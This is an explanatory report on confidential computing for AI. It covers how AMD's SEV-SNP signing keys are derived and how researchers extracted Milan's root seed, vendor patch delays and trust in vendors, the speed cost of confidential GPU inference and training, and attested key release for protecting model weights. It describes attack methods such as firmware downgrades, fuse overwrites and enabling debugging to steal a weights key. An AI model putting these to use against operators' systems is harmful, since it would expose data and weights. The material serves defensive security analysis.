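Version numbers are useful only if vulnerable firmware can't report a false one. In AMD's first two versions of SEV, each chip signed all its reports with one fixed key. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw in it to steal the key, and then sign reports containing any version number. SEV-SNP replaced that key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Shen and Qin (2026) reverse-engineered the VCEK in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

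Each chip has a secret 256-bit root seed stored in fuses, tiny links that the factory burns to record data permanently. At start-up, code built into the chip hashes the seed repeatedly and passes only the result to the firmware. Version numbers run from 0 to 255:

seed for version v = root seed hashed (255 − v) times

Newer firmware gets a seed that has been hashed fewer times. It can hash that seed further to get the seed for any older version, but older firmware would have to reverse a hash to get a newer version's seed.

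A toy example with four version numbers shows why. The "hash" squares a number and keeps the last two digits, and the root seed is 37.

| Firmware version | Times hashed | Calculation | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | None | 37 |
| 2 | 1 | 37² = 1,369 | 69 |
| 1 | 2 | 69² = 4,761 | 61 |
| 0 | 3 | 61² = 3,721 | 21 |

Version 2 can square its seed, 69, and keep the last two digits to get version 1's seed, 61. Version 1 can't reverse this, because 19, 31, 69 and 81 all have squares ending in 61, and any of the four could be version 2's seed. A real hash has far too many possible inputs to search.

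The hashing process runs for the bootloader, then the SEV firmware, then the processor's microcode. Each stage starts from the previous result, so the final signing key depends on all three versions. For example, AMD's fix for a 2025 microcode flaw requires version 24 of the SEV firmware on Milan. The SEV firmware stage hashes the seed 231 times for version 24, compared with 232 times for version 23.

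### The root seed extracted from Milan

Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attacker controls the host and can rewrite the server's stored firmware, for example through its remote-management controller.

The first attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on AMD's security processor. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted code. An attacker can therefore change the decryption key, and with it the code that the chip runs, without invalidating the signature. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 and raised the version number. An operator can still reinstall the old firmware, but as AMD intended, the attack then yields only the seed for the lowest bootloader version, which can't be used to derive newer keys.

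The second attack, BadFuse, gets the root seed itself. The chip blocks software from reading the seed's fuses after start-up, but the security processor can still write to them. The researchers exploited this in two independent ways. In one, they made the chip accept their own firmware as version 255, which receives the root seed unhashed. In the other, they inferred the seed from how changes to the fuses affected the derived key.

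Anyone with the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. As with the forgeries in TEE.fail, the server behind the report may have no protection at all. Raising the minimum version wouldn't help, so the hospital would have to reject all Milan processors or accept only chips it had reason to trust.

The later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which stops MilanLaunchy. The experiments used only Milan, so it is unknown whether newer chips protect their fuses from being overwritten. Even if they don't, an attacker would need another way to run code on the security processor.

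The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to wait until 12 May to publish, because the flaw also affects some Threadripper PRO workstation processors. On that day, AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) described the flaw as a "legacy attack" that the company had mitigated in 2021. The notice does not mention the seed. Shen and Qin had reported BadFuse on 8 April, and AMD replied three weeks later that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy and therefore on a known flaw.

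AMD is right about the dependency, but in its reply it overlooks that the VCEK is meant to stay safe even when an attacker has taken over old firmware. AMD's 2021 fix relies on that. Shen and Qin suggest write-protecting the fuses and using error checks that would reject an altered seed. Milan already has such checks, but AMD leaves them switched off.

Intel has had a similar problem. In March 2026, a researcher extracted an SGX root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel processor for PCs. That key is also in fuses, so Intel can't replace it.

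### How long repairs took

Vendors usually give the date of a fix in their notices but often don't say when they learned of the flaw, so the full delay is known in only a few cases.

| Flaw | Reported to vendor | Fix | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downfall (Intel) | About a year before publication | August 2023 | August 2023 |
| Microcode signatures (AMD) | Not given | December 2024 for Zen 1 to Zen 4 servers, April 2025 planned for Zen 5 | February 2025 |
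| Heracles (AMD) | January 2025 | May 2025, as a specification for an optional restriction | 2025 |
| StackWarp (AMD) | Not given | June and July 2025 for EPYC 9005 | January 2026 |
| BadFuse (AMD) | April 2026 | None planned | 2026 |
| SKYFALL (AMD) | Not given | Microcode in August 2026, platform firmware planned for November | November 2026 |
| Mior (AMD) | Not given | SEV firmware in August 2026, platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |
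| TDX migration flaws (Intel) | Not given | November 2026 | November 2026 |

Intel's response to broken SGX machines has improved in one respect. After ÆPIC Leak in 2022, some vulnerable machines continued to pass attestation for months. When Downfall became public a year later, Intel released the data needed to reject unpatched machines that same day, through the new "early" option. Customers who know about this option can use the data immediately, but the rest wait a year for it.

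Google researchers found that AMD's processors did not properly check signatures on microcode, which controls how a processor carries out its instructions. An administrator of the host could therefore load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP. AMD had fixes for most server generations before it published the flaw in February 2025, but it did not add Zen 5 to the affected list until April. For those two months, Zen 5 customers could not tell from AMD's public notice that they needed a fix. Confirming the fix through attestation also required a new BIOS and a restart.

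For StackWarp, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the minimum microcode versions that customers should require in attestation reports. The fix for EPYC 9005 processors was available about six months before the researchers published.

AMD had only part of the repair for Mior and SKYFALL ready when the attacks became public. The Hacker News reports that AMD dated the SEV firmware and microcode 12 August 2026, three months before publication. But it planned to send the platform firmware for Mior to server makers only in December. Server makers then have to turn it into BIOS updates, which operators have to install. *SKYFALL* also exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for related attacks from 2025, so a fully updated machine can still have a version of an old flaw.

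Intel disclosed serious TDX flaws three times in 2026. After February's fixes, Intel (2026) published another high-severity advisory for the TDX Module on 11 August. In November, Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities across their products, according to Kovacs (2026). OffSeq (2026) counts three critical ones in the helper CVMs that TDX uses to move running guests between servers. Intel has released patches for those three, while AMD expects to deliver some of its fixes as late as 2027.

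OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) records that one of the three lets an attacker bypass authentication by spoofing. Intel rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. No exploitation was known on the day of disclosure. The attacker needs local access and high privileges. A malicious operator has both, so the hospital can't take the reassurance from these requirements that most companies could for an ordinary server.

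### One company at the root

TCB recovery works only if the vendor is honest and keeps its keys safe. Intel designs the processor, signs its microcode, issues its certificates and decides which versions count as current. Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, points out that attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel root certificate.

Intel also decides when a chip becomes too old to trust. After general updates end, Intel may offer more for a fee. Once a chip reaches the end of its servicing life, Intel stops assessing it for flaws, and the chip no longer passes verification against the newest data. This protects customers from chips that nobody is checking, but it also lets Intel end a working server's usefulness as a TEE.

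A state with power over a vendor could order it to sign malicious firmware that carries a current version number, or to certify a key held in ordinary software. The state could then use that key to sign any attestation report. The hospital's verifier would accept the reports in either case. A thief with the vendor's signing keys could carry out the same attacks.

AMD may hold another secret that a state would have reason to demand. It issues certificates for a chip's signing key at any combination of versions a customer requests. Three counters with 256 values each give about 16.8 million combinations per chip, so AMD probably stores the root seeds, or something equivalent, rather than a list of finished keys. A state that obtained them could forge reports for every generation of SEV-SNP without attacking any chip.

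The closest public precedent is from 2016, when a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to sign such software. That open question is a particular concern for customers outside the US, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

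### Ways to depend less on the vendor

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a block of circuits and firmware that chip designers can build into their products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began developing it together. Because the design is public, outsiders could spot a mistake like the one in Milan's signature check before a factory makes the chip. But a customer can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published design, and the manufacturer still signs the firmware. Caliptra also covers only a chip's identity and start-up, so it would not stop an interposer on the memory bus.

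Shen and Qin discuss another change to the root of trust, which would make the signing key depend on a hash of the firmware as well as its version number. Altered firmware would then get a different key. However, a machine could no longer produce reports for an older version, and the vendor could not issue several releases under one version number.

In 2025, a five-month outside audit of the TDX Module by Google found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses (Neowin, *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*). Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities. But Google concentrated on the module, and the critical flaws of November 2026 were in the separate migration software. An audit also can't rule out that the vendor will later sign something else if ordered to. Independent researchers may now have less incentive to look for flaws, because Intel appears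 to have suspended its rewards of up to $100,000 for each one (Downing, 2026, *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*).

Using several vendors helps only if an attacker has to compromise all of them. Suppose each of two vendors has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. The risk of exposing the data is 1 − 0.9² = 19% if compromising either vendor is enough, but 0.1² = 1% if the attacker must compromise both. On a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, compromising either vendor is usually enough, because both chips handle the prompts and weights in plaintext.

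A model owner could reduce the risk of exposing a stored decryption key by splitting it between an Intel machine and an AMD machine, so that neither half is useful alone. But the server that runs the model eventually has to combine the halves, and from then on a flaw in that one server is enough to expose the weights. The risks of relying on Intel and AMD also aren't fully independent, since one government could compel both companies to cooperate.

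AMD and Intel sign attestation reports with ECDSA. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one, which would let an attacker forge reports without compromising the vendor or the chip. Post-quantum signatures are designed to prevent this. Replacing ECDSA is less urgent than replacing the encryption on network traffic, which an eavesdropper can record now and decrypt later, because a forged report is useful only while verifiers still accept the old signatures. But servers stay in use for years, and vendors can't update the keys and code built into them. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography as it moves from SGX to TDX. Post-quantum signatures would not stop a vendor from signing a false certificate under a court order.

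## What confidential training and inference cost in speed

A GPU in confidential mode does arithmetic at almost its normal speed. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed large matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA B300 at 99.8% of the normal rate. But when the same GPU ran language models, confidential mode cut the number of tokens it produced per second by 1% to 28%. Most of the loss comes from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU, so the size of the loss depends on how often the software does that.

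### Where the time goes

Data crosses the PCIe link through staging buffers, and the CPU must encrypt or decrypt all of it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that only about one CPU core does this work for each GPU, and that it handles about 10 GB per second. Using 16 threads instead of one halved the speed of transfers to the GPU. On the B300, confidential computing cut the speed of those transfers from 55 to 11 GB per second. Yin and Wang raised it to 34 GB per second by splitting the work between several processes, each with its own access to the encrypted channels.

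Waiting for data to be copied can slow inference more than the encryption itself. Inference software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which may leave the GPU idle.

The CPU also sends the GPU a command over an encrypted channel for each small piece of work. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

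When a model runs on several Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs also have to encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. This slowed direct copies between B200s by 11% to 18% and increased the time for a very small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For all-reduce, the operation that combines results from all the GPUs, the paper reports a loss of about 10%, but its figures show a drop from 185 to 156 GB per second, which is 16%.

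### One decoding step

A language model processes the whole prompt, then generates its reply one token at a time, with one decoding step per token. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one such step for eight simultaneous requests, using about 181 commands.

| How the CPU sends the commands | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
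| Recorded as one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

A graph is a sequence of commands that the software records once and then launches as a unit. Confidential mode made the step take 4% longer with a graph and 2.4 times as long with separate commands.

The authors summarise the cost in a simple rule:

added time per step = number of commands × 12 µs

At 12 microseconds per command, 181 commands would account for 2,172 microseconds, or 58% of the 3,714-microsecond gap that Asad and Grunseid measured. The measured gap averages 20.5 microseconds per command, and they do not reconcile the two numbers. They call 12 microseconds "a floor" and report about 31 per command on a GPU that belonged to an eight-GPU group, but they don't apply this to the example.

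The rule fits a real server better. In a test of a Qwen model with nine billion weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, confidential computing raised the time per step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The extra 2.28 milliseconds is close to 12 microseconds for each of the roughly 185 commands that vLLM sends per step. It sends that many because it records each step as many short graphs instead of one.

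That match doesn't prove that the commands caused the delay. Yin and Wang timed individual operations in vLLM on a B300 and traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds of added time to 1,138 small copies to the GPU, about six per step. In their tests, sending commands one at a time slowed the GPU equally in both modes, which conflicts with the example above. Their evidence about vLLM is more direct, though they used a different GPU and model. Under either explanation, software should contact the GPU less often and do more each time.

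### Paired tests on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid tested one server with eight B200 GPUs, switching TDX and GPU confidential mode on or off together and keeping the disks and models the same. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference, so they have a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns, though they also reported large ones.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
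|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model | 4 | About 1.5% of throughput |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% of throughput |
| Qwen2.5-72B with patched software | 1 | Usually under 1% of throughput |
| Qwen3-8B with stock software | 1 | 34% to 39% of throughput |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 8 | 10% to 13% more time |

MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, but it uses only six billion of them for each token. Because it uses so few, four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. They also had less traffic to encrypt between them.

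The MiniMax results are for prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048. With 256-token replies, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading a prompt and much less per step while writing, so the initial slowdown is a smaller share of the total time when the reply is long. The numbers are also noisy. Two single runs with identical settings gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, so the main MiniMax tests were repeated five times in each mode.

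The hospital from the earlier example would send long records and get short summaries back, which is the less favourable case. With 256-token replies, the loss in speed depended on how the software divided the model among GPUs. When pairs of GPUs shared the attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to each other, the loss on MiniMax grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000. A Qwen model with 397 billion weights ran with complete attention layers on every GPU, and its loss shrank from 11% to 2%. The two models differ in other ways, but the hospital has good reason to try the second arrangement.

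The 34% to 39% loss came from SGLang, another popular inference program, which in its standard form waited for every token to reach the CPU. A patch moves that wait to a separate thread. Together with full use of graphs, the patch removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU, although that result is for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The patch was not yet standard in mid-2026, so a customer should ask whether a provider uses it.

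In the worst SGLang test, confidential mode increased GPU energy per token by about 29%, although Asad and Grunseid conclude that it doesn't increase energy use. The GPU's power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was often idle, but throughput fell by a larger percentage.

Encrypted traffic between GPUs causes the training slowdown, and software can't easily remove it. The 10% to 13% figure applies to training with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes less time but much of the traffic stays the same, and confidential mode made a training step 24% longer.

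### Why other tests disagree

| Test | Hardware | Models | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, AMD processor | Llama 2 7B | 4% to 8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100, TDX | Mistral 7B, Qwen3 30B | 15% and 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, TDX | Llama 3.1 8B | 35% to 63% as reported |
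| NVIDIA | B300 server, TDX | Qwen3.5 397B | 1% to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, TDX | Several, from 26B to 120B | 1% to 28% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the losses were calculated. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym reported losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference in speed by the slower confidential result. The losses are 15% and 17% when measured against the ordinary server, as in the table. Schambach and colleagues, who tested EnclaveX, may have done the same. They report a 35% throughput loss at their largest batch, but they found that the time between tokens rose by 35%, which corresponds to a throughput loss of about 26%.

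The slowdown also depends on model size and batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU handles together. A delay of 2.28 milliseconds makes a 4.51-millisecond step 50% longer, but it would make a 22-millisecond step only 10% longer. Small models and small batches slow down most because their steps are short. EnclaveX's overhead was highest with one request at a time and lowest with 64. Faster GPUs also shorten the step. With a similar workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

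A server with spare capacity can absorb the delays, so the slowdown depends on load. The B300 lost only 1.1% when requests arrived at a steady 1.19 per second, but 13% to 28% at full load. On the H100, Qwen3 30B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 in ordinary mode. At 32 requests, the first token typically took 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% extra capacity.

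Software probably accounts for much of the rest. EnclaveX ran on an inference stack from early 2025, while NVIDIA used patched versions of SGLang and FlashInfer. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput results reached that level. NVIDIA's ordinary server ran without an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so full tuning might have increased its lead over the confidential server.

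It is less clear why two H100 tests with similar 7B models found different slowdowns, 4% to 8% in one and 15% in the other. Chrapek and colleagues compared two types of rented Azure machine, both with AMD processors. The later test used Intel processors on Google Cloud and didn't measure which operations accounted for the slowdown.

### Changing one setting

On Blackwell GPUs, operators can recover some throughput without a patch. vLLM's default setting is meant to overlap copying with computation, but in confidential mode it adds work without saving time. When Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential computing company Phala, turned it off, throughput on the B300 rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The ordinary server managed 4,522 with overlap on, so the loss shrank from 21% to 9%. A customer with an ordinary server would leave overlap on, which makes 9% the more useful figure.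 Yin and Wang conclude that the slowdown nearly vanishes, because they compare the two servers with overlap off on both. On an H200 in confidential mode, the setting made almost no difference.

A patch like the one for SGLang raised vLLM's throughput further under heavy load. The paper says the patch recovered up to 92% of the loss, but its figures show the confidential server reaching 92% of ordinary throughput, which is a recovery of about half the loss.

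### Running the model on a CPU instead

A model that runs entirely on a CPU sends no data to a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of about 5% to 6% for SGX and 6% to 11% for TDX when Llama 2 7B ran on a single processor. Using a virtual machine, even without TDX, caused a loss of 2% to 5%. Memory encryption was a major cause of the rest, and it mattered less when the processor spent more time calculating.

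On servers with two processors, TDX's loss grew to between 12% and 24% and SGX's overhead to as much as 230%, because the software often placed data in the wrong processor's memory and the link between the processors encrypts its traffic. Llama 2 70B needed both processors and generated text more slowly than a typical person reads.

The CPU was still cheaper for small jobs. A confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token with one request at a time, and about the same as the CPU at a batch size of about 128. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU, turning the CPU's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage at a batch size of four. The comparison used a 7B model and Google's spot prices for CPUs, and Intel supplied hardware and feedback. It suggests that a CPU is enough for a clinic that occasionally runs a small model, but not for a busy hospital that runs a large one.

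### Start-up, networks and large training runs

Most benchmarks begin once the model is running, so there is little evidence about start-up. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) reports that, without a GPU, a CVM boots in 8.3 seconds and an ordinary virtual machine in 3.7. *Reducio* (2026) lists CVM boot times from 0.3 to 6.8 seconds. Schambach and colleagues timed attestation of a CVM and an H200 at 1.16 seconds, but their verifier ran on the same server, already had Intel's certificates and skipped a signature check. A remote verifier would probably take longer. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it hardly affects a server that runs for weeks.

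Loading the model can take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model of about 63 GB, with vLLM's standard method. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. They don't report a loading time for an ordinary server, so the 34-fold improvement doesn't show how much confidential mode had slowed loading.

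Services that frequently swap models go through the loading delay with every swap. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher in ordinary mode, which means confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%.

Traffic between servers could be a bigger problem. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. At those speeds, sending the 140 GB of gradients from one copy of a 70-billion-weight model would take 47 seconds instead of 3.5. Encrypting the network traffic would add more time. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, so they did not measure traffic between servers.

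Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported that confidential training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long as ordinary training on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. NVIDIA had not yet released the software for confidential training on several GPUs, so they simulated the encryption with their own code. Blackwell's encryption circuits have since made those figures obsolete for a single server. The researchers' remedy of sending gradients in fewer, larger pieces is still relevant, because it cut the worst slowdown from 41.6-fold to threefold.

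None of these studies measured a training run across many servers. The 10% to 13% slowdown on one B200 server is therefore a poor guide to a frontier run, where much of the traffic travels between servers.

### What customers pay

Cloud companies charge little or nothing extra for confidential mode itself. Microsoft's confidential H100 machine costs $6.98 an hour in its East US 2 region, the same as the ordinary version, according to CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* and *Standard NC40ads H100 v5*. But the confidential machine is available in only four regions, compared with 28 for the ordinary one.

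Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of $0.0025498 an hour for each virtual processor in a confidential H100 machine. The machine that Wang and colleagues used has 26 virtual processors, so its surcharge is about seven cents an hour.

Lost throughput usually costs more than the surcharge. On a machine that costs $6.98 an hour, a 15% loss makes each token about 18% more expensive, as if the machine cost $8.21 an hour. A 3% loss would raise the effective price to only $7.20, so well-configured software can save the customer about a dollar an hour per GPU.

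## Protecting model weights with attested key release

For a model owner, keeping the weights secret may be well worth the speed lost in confidential mode. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. It estimates that anyone who stole the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the owner's limits or monitoring.

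In attested key release, the owner encrypts the model weights, and a key service gives the decryption key only to a confidential virtual machine whose attestation report meets a written policy. Anyone else who obtains the file, including the operator who stores it, has only ciphertext.

### How a server gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is an AI security company. Their design can use envelope encryption, which needs two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which stays in the key service, encrypts or "wraps" the data key:

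encrypted weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)

wrapped key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

In the hospital example, the model owner could leave both results in the data-centre company's storage. Details vary between systems, but a server typically gets the key like this:

1. The CVM boots and generates a new key pair. The private key stays in the CVM's memory.
2. The chip signs an attestation report that contains a hash of the public key and a nonce from the key service.
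3. The CVM sends the key service this report, the GPU's report, the public key and the wrapped data key.
4. The key service verifies the reports and compares them with the policy.
5. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the CVM's public key.
6. The CVM recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted channel.

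The host relays these messages but can't use them, because the signed report is tied to the CVM's public key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the same order, in which the CVM receives the key and decrypts the model only after attestation succeeds.

The program that does this can't contain any secrets of its own, because the operator can read its image before it starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, generic loader that works with many models, so that the approved code rarely has to change.

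### A sample policy

The hospital's model owner might write this policy for a deployment of 40 servers:

| Line | Required value | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Genuine AMD chip with SEV-SNP | Ordinary servers |
| Launch measurement | Hash of the approved guest image | Altered guests |
| Debugging | Off | Guests whose memory the hypervisor can read |
| Firmware | At or above a set version | Servers with flaws that AMD has fixed |
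| Program | Hash of the inference program and its start-up settings | Other programs in the same guest |
| GPU | Genuine H100 in confidential mode | Unprotected GPUs and developer mode |
| Number of servers | 40 at most | Unexpected copies |

If the owner's key release policy doesn't require debugging to be off, a dishonest operator can start the approved image with debugging on. The launch measurement still matches because SEV-SNP reports the debugging setting separately. The signature is also genuine and the firmware is current, so the key service releases the key to a CVM whose memory the hypervisor can read. The operator can then copy the key and decrypt the weights.

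Without the firmware line, the key service would accept a server on which the operator had reinstalled old, vulnerable firmware. Old versions of the owner's own software can cause the same problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which an attacker runs a retired version of the approved program and exploits a known bug in it. The owner therefore has to remove old measurements from the policy as well as add new ones.

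The program line matters most when several containers share a CVM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this case in the company's version of Kubernetes, where one attestation covers a whole node (a machine in the cluster). Two pods on the same node produce the same launch measurement even if they run different software, so a policy that checked only this measurement would let any pod fetch another's key. The company's policy therefore specifies the exact container image and its start-up arguments, because different arguments can change what the same image does with the weights.

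### Restarts, rotation and scaling

A CVM loses its private key when it restarts, so it has to attest again. If the key service is down, running servers can continue but restarted ones can't load the model. A large deployment therefore needs several copies of the key service, and each copy is another target for attackers.

Replacing the master key takes little computation because the service only has to re-wrap a 32-byte data key, while replacing the data key requires re-encrypting the whole model. Neither helps if a thief already has the old data key and the old encrypted file. A thief with only the encrypted file can keep it in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

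Large models can also be too big for a cipher to encrypt in one message. AES-GCM's limit is about 69 GB, so the owner would have to split a 140 GB model into at least three pieces, each with its own initialisation vector.

A deployment that adds servers automatically also releases keys automatically, so nobody reviews most releases as they happen. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve any copying of the full weights and fix the number of copies in advance. A key service can enforce that limit by refusing keys to any additional server and alerting someone. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

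### Who can change the policy

Anyone who can edit the policy can get the weights by approving their own machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | It may already support attestation | The cloud company, or a thief with the owner's administrator account, can approve a new recipient |
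| The owner's own machine | The cloud company can't edit the policy | The owner has to build the service, secure it and verify reports correctly |
| Inside a TEE | The master key never leaves the TEE | The service is hard to build, and a flaw in the TEE can expose the key |

In their example of the first arrangement, a thief takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key and makes one edit that grants them permission to use it, without having to attack a TEE. This arrangement would be a poor choice for the hospital's model owner because the company that stores the encrypted weights would also control the key.

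If the key service runs in a TEE and the only copies of the master key are in the memory of CVMs, the owner loses the key when all of those CVMs stop, even if they are later restarted. A backup would prevent this, but it would need as much protection as the key itself. RAND's highest security level forbids key recovery systems.

Requiring several people to approve a change reduces the risk from any one of them. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that staff ask a colleague for temporary access with a stated reason. For sensitive code, RAND recommends two approvers and, at a higher security level, a delay of at least 24 hours so that others can block a malicious change. The same rules would suit a key-release policy, but the key service has to enforce them itself, for example by rejecting any policy that lacks signatures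 from three of five named people. Otherwise an administrator could bypass the approvals by editing the service's database.

### What RAND recommends

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. RAND sets three conditions:

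- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and stays there.
- The TEE runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.

Current hardware doesn't meet the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs lacked this protection, and interposer attacks have since shown that server processors lack it too. The second condition rules out the common form of attested key release, in which an outside service holds the key. An owner can meet the third condition, but only by auditing a large amount of inference software or cutting it down substantially.

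The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, but RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. Confidential computing is one of many SL4 measures. Another is a hardware limit on outgoing data that allows no more than about 5% of the weights' total size to leave per year. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to extract a full model, or about five if they first compressed it from 16 bits per weight to four.

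That limit does little to protect the key. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 1,600 bytes per second, enough to leak a 32-byte key almost instantly. The owner therefore needs to keep the encrypted copies behind the same barrier. RAND's SL4 calls for isolated storage, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow encrypted weights in less secure places such as cloud storage.

### What developers have proposed

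Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a system with a more modest aim. Some AI chips don't fully support confidential computing, so a small trusted loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the chip. Most of the inference software stays outside the loader and never handles plaintext weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it.

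Anthropic said it would rely for now on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The loader could therefore protect the weights from a break-in to Anthropic's inference software, but not from a dishonest compute provider. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and did not commit to a final design. It was considering further safeguards in the loader, such as limiting outgoing data or running the model only with a signature from a safety classifier.

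*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes composition attacks, which signed code doesn't prevent. In these attacks, a compromised host combines operations that are each harmless and approved into a sequence that leaks the weights. Anthropic's loader could be vulnerable if the untrusted software can choose the order of the signed programs. The standard is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. It suggests using either firmware that accepts only approved sequences or larger combined programs that someone has checked as a whole.

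The same draft finds gaps in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, whose memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU. It proposes keeping every system that handles the weights on an isolated network within one building, with a physical limit on outgoing data as the last barrier. Larger amounts of data would have to move between buildings on encrypted disks, which might make training across several sites impractical.

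Other developers have described similar goals. In 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for GPUs that can prove they are genuine and weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. Jang reports that at Google DeepMind's highest security level, weights should be "generally not accessible to humans".

### Who uses it in production

There is little evidence of production use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible security work, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. The paper describes projects to bring it to production inference as "underway", between Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure and between Amazon and Anthropic on AWS, but calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. The possible obstacles it lists include managing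 keys at scale and investigating an incident without looking inside the TEE.

The closest thing to a report of actual use comes from the chip vendor NVIDIA, whose *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, as using confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs for models on customers' premises. Cohere, a smaller developer, offers an encrypted inference service, but its *Security Model* describes the service as protection for prompts and responses.

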